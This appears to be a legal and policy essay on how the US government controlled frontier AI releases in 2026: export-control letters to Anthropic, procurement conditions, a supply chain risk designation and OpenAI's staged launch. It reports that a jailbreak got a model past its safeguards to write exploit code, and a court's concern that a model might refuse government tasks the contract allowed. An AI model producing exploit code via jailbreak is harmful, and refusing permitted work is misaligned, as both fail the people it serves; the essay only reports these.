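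It also does not easily explain the events of May. If the order would have entrenched the leading developers, Musk and Zuckerberg had reason to want to be included, yet they lobbied against it. Perhaps they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to gain more, or Zuckerberg thought the scheme would suit Meta's open models badly. Either is plausible, but both men could have disliked a 90-day review without thinking about chokepoints.

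## Export controls used to withdraw a released model

Under the June order's terms, a developer could ignore the voluntary scheme and sell its model to anyone. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw its newest public model, according to his administration. That evening, the company learned it needed a government licence to let any foreigner use the model.

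### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Government officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

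The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that this made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A White House official told Politico that officials turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

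Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them.

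The case for urgency looks weak on the public evidence. Anthropic later tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, no developer could release a new model.

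The government may have known more than it disclosed. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Anonymous sources suggested that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed.

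Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says that CAISI, the department's testing office, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

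Lutnick attached conditions to his second step in a letter of 30 June, which listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

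Anthropic also announced that it would give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some of this continued earlier work. Nobody has published the detailed terms behind Lutnick's letter, so it is unclear whether withdrawing early access would breach them. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

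### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through rules called the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally checks whether its product is on a published control list and, if so, whether the destination requires a licence.

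Some products need a licence because of who will use them, even if they are not on the list. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (section 744.22 of the regulations) requires a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that the item is meant for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

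Under section 744.22(b), BIS can tell an exporter that specific exports now need a licence because it sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up with military-intelligence users. BIS has this power because an exporter may not know what the government knows about a buyer. The notice, called an "is informed" letter, can be confidential and takes effect immediately.

The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly, under a related power over weapons of mass destruction, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters often came before a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it applied to every foreigner in the world. Lutnick named the legal category of risk, diversion to military intelligence, but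 gave no facts to support it, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lutnick also relied on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 4817 allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress expected officials to impose some controls by letter. But the controls apply to technology that officials have "identified" through a process that involves several agencies and must include a notice and comment period.

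The ban could cover people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the release legally counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France. Green card holders are not considered foreign persons under the rule.

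### Is answering a prompt an export?

To defend the letter in court, the government would have had to explain what Anthropic was exporting when a foreigner used Fable 5. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But they stay on the servers when someone uses Fable 5 over the internet. A control on the weights would therefore affect foreign employees who work with them directly, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

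The outputs reach every user, so it is easy to argue that Anthropic "releases" them. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models and mentioned neither particular outputs nor the controlled items they might help someone make. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that outputs the model has not yet produced are at most something a user might obtain, and that BIS has said potential access is not a release.

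That leaves access itself, which is what the letter restricted. It is also where the government's position is weakest.

A model's user sends a prompt and gets back text without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Cloud software works the same way, and BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of such software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access. The advisory opinions are better evidence, since legislators sometimes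 pass a bill only to settle a doubt about existing law.

The rules on software supply another argument. Programmers write source code, which is then translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. A chatbot's reply reveals much less about the model than object code reveals about a program. This argument helps only foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion applies to deemed exports. For a user in Toronto, the government would have to show that Anthropic had sent the model to Canada, which is hard if the model never left an American server.

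A third argument is that the regulations do not apply to published software. The Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this, since Fable 5 was widely available. The argument is less convincing than the other two, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but kept the weights secret, and it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about cloud services, which depends on users never having received the software.

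The government's best reply would probably be distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic could hardly dismiss the danger, since it has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. According to the Harvard essay, object code does not become source code because it can be reverse engineered, so a reply should not count as a release of the model because the model can be distilled. Distillation would also be a better reason to restrict bulk users than to stop one Canadian programmer from asking a question, and the dispute in June was about a jailbreak rather than distillation.

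Even if access were an export, Lutnick would still need to justify the breadth of the ban. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The government could reasonably argue that a narrower ban would fail because a listed country would use an account in an unlisted one. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

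Section 4817 would also be difficult to rely on. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the required interagency and public process (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. He may be right about section 744.22, but section 4817 covers only technology that officials have already identified. Officials could not have run a comment period on Fable 5 in the three days after its release, so they would need to show that they had earlier identified a broader category that included it.

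Section 4817 also bars the department from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b) of Title 50, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films from emergency sanctions. This extends the protection to export controls on emerging technologies, although the Harvard essay treats it as a limit on sanctions law that export regulations lack. A court would have to decide whether a model, or the text it writes, counts as informational material.

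Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, calls the framework "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because they were judging different things. The department can probably stop Anthropic from giving its model weights to foreigners, but the claim that it can control every foreigner's use of a hosted model is much weaker. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept the department's reading of the statute.

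The Biden administration had created a more conventional route in January 2025 with a rule that put some model weights on the export control list. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, complaining of "burdensome new regulatory requirements".

### Why the department could skip the usual steps

Commerce did not need to propose the restriction, take comments or publish reasons. With narrow exceptions, section 4821 of Title 50 exempts work under the export control statute from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of Title 5. These parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) define a rule, require notice and comment, and let courts review agency actions.

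The department would have had this exemption even if it had restricted every frontier developer, but writing to a single company let it avoid other steps. The President must notify two congressional committees of any amendment to the export regulations in advance and explain the reasons for it, but a letter does not amend the regulations. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said a letter that creates a licence requirement does not need their formal sign-off.

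Congress put the section 4817 comment period in the export statute itself, so an exemption from the APA does not remove it. The department therefore has a reason to rely mainly on section 744.22, which has no comment requirement but is tied to military intelligence.

A company that challenges export controls in court cannot use the APA to argue that the department ignored evidence or treated similar models differently, which were Anthropic's main complaints. It can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. It might also argue that the exemption from APA review does not apply, because an action the export statute does not allow is not an action "under" that statute.

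### *Legion Legaltech v. United States*

A customer tried to bring such a case. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., asked the court to cancel the directive, and said it would seek an order suspending the directive in the meantime. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind while AI is advancing so quickly cannot catch up.

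Legion was a well-chosen plaintiff because it was an American business with staff in a friendly country and no apparent link to foreign intelligence. It argued that the directive exceeded the authority granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Lutnick had reportedly not relied on IEEPA, so Legion may have wanted to rule it out as a fallback. Treasury sanctions under IEEPA already restrict some cloud services to Russia. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were protected informational materials.

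The court never had to decide the case because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on 31 July. Anthropic was not a party, and while the models were offline it told reporters it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter. A developer that needs the department to lift a restriction has good reason not to sue it, and Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The restriction lasted 18 days, and lawsuits usually take longer. If the department uses the same legal theory again and withdraws that letter within weeks too, the theory could go untested in court for years.

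### Was it regulation, and did it break the order's promise?

The 12 June letter was regulation in the ordinary sense, because it created a new legal duty that Anthropic would have risked prosecution by ignoring. It mostly doesn't qualify under the formal definitions, because it went to a single company and export law has its own exemption from the APA. Only the definition in Executive Order 14192, Trump's deregulation order, is broad enough to include the letter, unless the national security exemption applies.

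Several critics saw a conflict between the directive and Executive Order 14409. Spencer Fane contrasts the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing" with the criminal penalties that back the directive. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* argues that the shutdown conflicted with the administration's voluntary approach. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the department acted before the order's classified tests could have existed.

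The letter imposed a licensing requirement on distributing a frontier model, which is almost exactly what section 3(c) describes. But the disclaimer in the White House's order covers only section 3, and Lutnick relied on the export statute, so the letter did not legally contradict the order.

The stronger evidence against the claim that the scheme is voluntary came a month later. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, who heads BIS, the bureau that had written to Anthropic, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His answer attached a penalty to staying out, although the order itself contains none.

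Within days of the letter, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had created a bad licensing regime, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. It also argued that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic would have to withdraw it altogether. An official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences supports this, because it suggests that the concern went beyond foreign users. Even so, the letter was a recall of two models already in use. No law required the next developer to get permission before a release, though OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request two weeks later.

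A published rule could have given every developer the same warning. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 holding category on its control list to specify the technical features that make a model a concern. A company could then judge before a launch whether its model raised concern, but the rule would also be a general regulation of AI models under most of the definitions of regulation that did not cover the letter. At the July hearing, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

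## Government contracts as a way to impose conditions

A company can decline to sell to the government if it dislikes a contract term, so the law generally treats the term as part of an offer rather than a command. By contrast, a company that ignores an export control letter risks prosecution. Declining to sell is harder when the buyer is very large. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios observed in March 2026 that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules far beyond military systems.

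Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, expects the June order's voluntary scheme to become compulsory through government contracts. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), she argues that agencies can make participation a condition of federal business even if no statute or regulation ever mentions a licence.

### How a preference becomes a duty

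Tillipman describes three ways to impose conditions through government contracts. One is for Congress to write a purchasing standard into a statute, as it did in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Section 508 doesn't regulate the commercial market, but vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two, and other large buyers began asking for the same accessibility paperwork. Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier models.

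The executive branch can also act formally without Congress. A President signs an order, the White House budget office explains the order in a memorandum, and agencies rewrite their contract clauses to match. Agencies can amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases, or approve a "deviation" from it, which can take effect before the rulebook changes.

Officials at a single agency can use the third route without a statute or presidential order. They can make participation in the frontier-model review one of the criteria in a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. A contracting officer can also consider participation when deciding whether a company is reliable enough to hold a contract. This route is the hardest for outsiders to track because the terms are scattered across thousands of solicitations.

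Suppose an agency wants an AI system to find flaws in its software. If showing the model to the government is a pass/fail condition, a developer that has not done so cannot win the contract at any price. If it only earns a scoring advantage, that developer can still bid, but a rival that took part gets a higher technical rating. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Officials can still truthfully say that nobody has to take part.

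These terms can reach a developer that has never signed a federal contract. Agencies often buy AI inside another company's product, and a "flow-down" clause requires that company to put the same terms in its subcontracts. Even without such a clause, the company has to certify that it complies with its own contract. A false certification can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, so the company has good reason to demand matching promises from the developer.

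Tillipman also expects agencies to rely on the central review because their buyers cannot test a model's hacking ability themselves. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out AI systems. A "covered" designation marks a model as potentially dangerous, but a developer could still advertise that its model had been through the process.

### Two precedents from computer security

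The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in December 2011 as a budget office memorandum on how agencies should approve cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

Tillipman traces the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. For years defence contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance with the resulting security standards. The Pentagon announced the certification programme in 2019, cut its five levels to three in 2021 after industry complaints, and began putting the requirement into contracts in November 2025.

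FedRAMP and CMMC both support Tillipman's claim that voluntary or internal standards can become mandatory, but CMMC took 15 years, partly because contractors opposed it. She also chose two programmes that became compulsory, while the general Cybersecurity Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014 is still voluntary for most private companies. Vendors could read the FedRAMP and CMMC requirements, but the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. A losing bidder could challenge the visible terms of a solicitation but might never see the test behind them.

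### Contract terms for AI so far

The clearest AI example is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but that it had a duty to be selective about the models it buys. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in a memorandum to put these principles into their contracts.

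The Energy Department then issued a letter to its contracting officers that treats compliance as "material" to whether a company can win a contract and get paid. This matters because the False Claims Act punishes only material false statements. The department's 2026 clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, and a breach can end the contract. By 2026, a preference that Trump announced in 2025 had become a duty for companies several contracts away from the government, much faster than in either security programme.

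The Pentagon went further on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not add their own restrictions on how it uses AI. In June, days after the order on frontier models, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Tillipman, it covers subcontractors as well as contractors, and directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. A "pattern of conduct" is a much looser test than whether a product meets its specification.

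No published federal contract clause or solicitation appears to mention covered frontier models, so Tillipman's prediction remains unconfirmed for the review scheme. A classified contract could contain such a term without outsiders knowing. The bias and lawful-use clauses show that agencies have the means to impose one.

### When buying becomes regulating

A President who wants to put a condition in contracts across the government usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949. It lets him set policies he considers necessary for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Courts have disagreed for decades about how broad this power is.

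An early case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), closely resembles the present dispute. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter set wage and price limits that he called voluntary, then told agencies to withhold contracts worth more than $5 million from companies that exceeded them. Congress had provided that its wage and price monitoring law did not authorise "mandatory economic controls". Unions sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the programme. The judges accepted that lower inflation would save the government money, and reasoned that the limits were not mandatory because nobody has a right to a government contract. A court that followed *Kahn* would probably not read the disclaimer in section 3(c) of the June order as a ban on procurement conditions.

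The same court limited the use of contract conditions in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Bill Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. His lawyers argued that he was acting only as a buyer, since long strikes could delay the government's orders. The judges found the order regulatory because it set labour policy for thousands of companies and millions of workers. They struck it down because federal labour law already allowed employers to hire permanent replacements.

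Six years later, in *Allbaugh*, the D.C. Circuit upheld President George W. Bush's order on union agreements, partly because it applied only to projects the government was paying for. On this reasoning, a condition counts as regulatory if it concerns a company's conduct outside its work under the contract.

More recent cases have focused on the Procurement Act itself. In 2021 President Joe Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) that he had probably exceeded his authority under the Act, since Congress had not clearly given him such broad power over contractors' workforces. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2023 but withdrew its decision after Biden ended the mandate.

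Courts split over Biden's order setting a $15 minimum wage for federal contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit in 2024 and the Fifth Circuit in 2025 sided with the government, while the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that the Procurement Act did not authorise the wage. Trump revoked the order in March 2025. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so the result of a challenge may depend on where a company sues.

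For AI, whether a clause was lawful would depend largely on how far it reached. An agency could require that any model it buys for cyber defence has gone through the government's review. This would probably be lawful under all these cases because it concerns the product and its use. Procurement statutes let an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require, but an agency worried about hacking could easily explain this need.

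A clause requiring a supplier to submit every covered model before release, including models it never sells to the government, would be regulatory under *Reich* and *Allbaugh*, but that alone would not make it unlawful. Clinton's order failed in court because it conflicted with a right under labour law, and no federal statute gives an AI developer a comparable right to release models without review. If the President imposed the clause across the government, he would still need the Procurement Act to cover it. He could argue that reviewing dangerous models protects federal networks and saves money. That argument has a fair chance under *Kahn* but a poor one in the Eleventh Circuit.

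The First Amendment also limits the conditions the government can attach to contracts. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not require groups receiving its AIDS funding to adopt its view on prostitution, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded programme. The Energy Department therefore takes less legal risk by requiring neutral answers from a model it buys than by dictating the answers the developer's chatbot gives the public.

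### The supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

The government's harshest use of its buying power against an AI company began with a dispute over the Pentagon's lawful-use clause. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

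On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access that day.

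According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, the first time the designation had been applied to an American company. He used two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under FASCSA.

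In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an open disagreement over contract terms did not make Anthropic an adversary. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after the two posts. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the memorandum's author told Anthropic in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

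The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. It argued that the social media post announcing the ban should therefore have no legal effect, but Lin disagreed. She treated the post as a final agency action that a court could review under the Administrative Procedure Act, partly because the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly refusing future contracts. She cited a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit found that an Environmental Protection Agency press release was a binding regulation.

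Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She cited *Dalton v. Specter* in rejecting the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view of FASCSA. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

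Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task that officials believed the contract allowed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited earlier refusals of government users' requests. Lin had considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

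In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read FASCSA as a law against deliberate, deceptive subversion and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about ordinary licensing terms.

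The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, since only section 3252 mentions an adversary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the D.C. majority as having "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California. But the courts conflict on motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The four-page memorandum supports both accounts, because it lists Anthropic's restrictive terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons the risk had grown.

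Refusing the clause was reason enough for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it is more doubtful that it justified a designation. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government could just not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government answered in the California case that ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Claude inside subcontractors' products. That is a gap if the Pentagon stops only its own purchases, but Lin pointed out that the concern was absent from the memorandum and that existing rules already limit subcontracts with excluded companies.

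| Measure | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | No statute cited in the post | Lin has blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Blocked |
| Designation under section 3252 | A law aimed at adversaries | Struck down |
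| Designation under FASCSA | A law covering "any person" | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that two standard Federal Acquisition Regulation clauses may require contractors to find Anthropic products in their government work, report them and stop using them if told to. Depending on the case, these requirements may also cover a contractor's general office work.

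By the standard of *Reich* and *Allbaugh*, Hegseth's post was regulation because it tried to control private business unrelated to any military contract. The FASCSA designation is closer to a purchasing decision, but it also binds other companies, and the D.C. Circuit's reading lets the Pentagon punish a supplier for holding out over terms. In *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, Lyskawa (2026) reported that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

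On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

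## When a government request becomes a command

In June 2026 officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and it did. They did not use a contract, a rule or an export letter. Whether the law would treat the request as advice or as an order depends largely on what OpenAI had reason to expect if it refused.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20.

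Two White House offices made the request: the National Cyber Director's office and the science office. On 24 June Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the export letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed.

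According to The Decoder, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. OpenAI described the process more mildly to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with a few trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. On X, Altman called it "bad news" and said it replaced the open launch OpenAI had planned. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". In its formal statement, OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who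 defend computer networks. The company was accepting it for now as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The testing office CAISI had run further tests, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the wording, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light. Altman said the company made the "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but he did not describe them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July,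 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

### Releases after July

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the government's review before its release. It was the first model that OpenAI itself classed as having a critical level of cyber capability. Altman said the review was not mandatory, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). The company began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The government was still sending laboratories the names of "cleared" partners on 17 September, according to the index of withheld records it gave Protect Democracy, though OpenAI may have phased the release for its own reasons.

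Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company made that choice itself, as Anthropic did when it decided in April to restrict Mythos Preview. A delayed launch alone is therefore weak evidence of government pressure.

Nobody has to disclose participation, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the autumn's other releases went through the review or whether any developer declined.

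### The argument that this is licensing

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government now sets the standards a frontier model must meet, chooses who gets the model early and decides when the public can have it. A licensing agency does the same things. Conner accepts that the export controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he sees them as an implicit threat to every later developer. He also worries that a president could abuse the arrangement, and gives hypothetical examples. Officials could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart, or delay a company when the president's family has invested in its rival.

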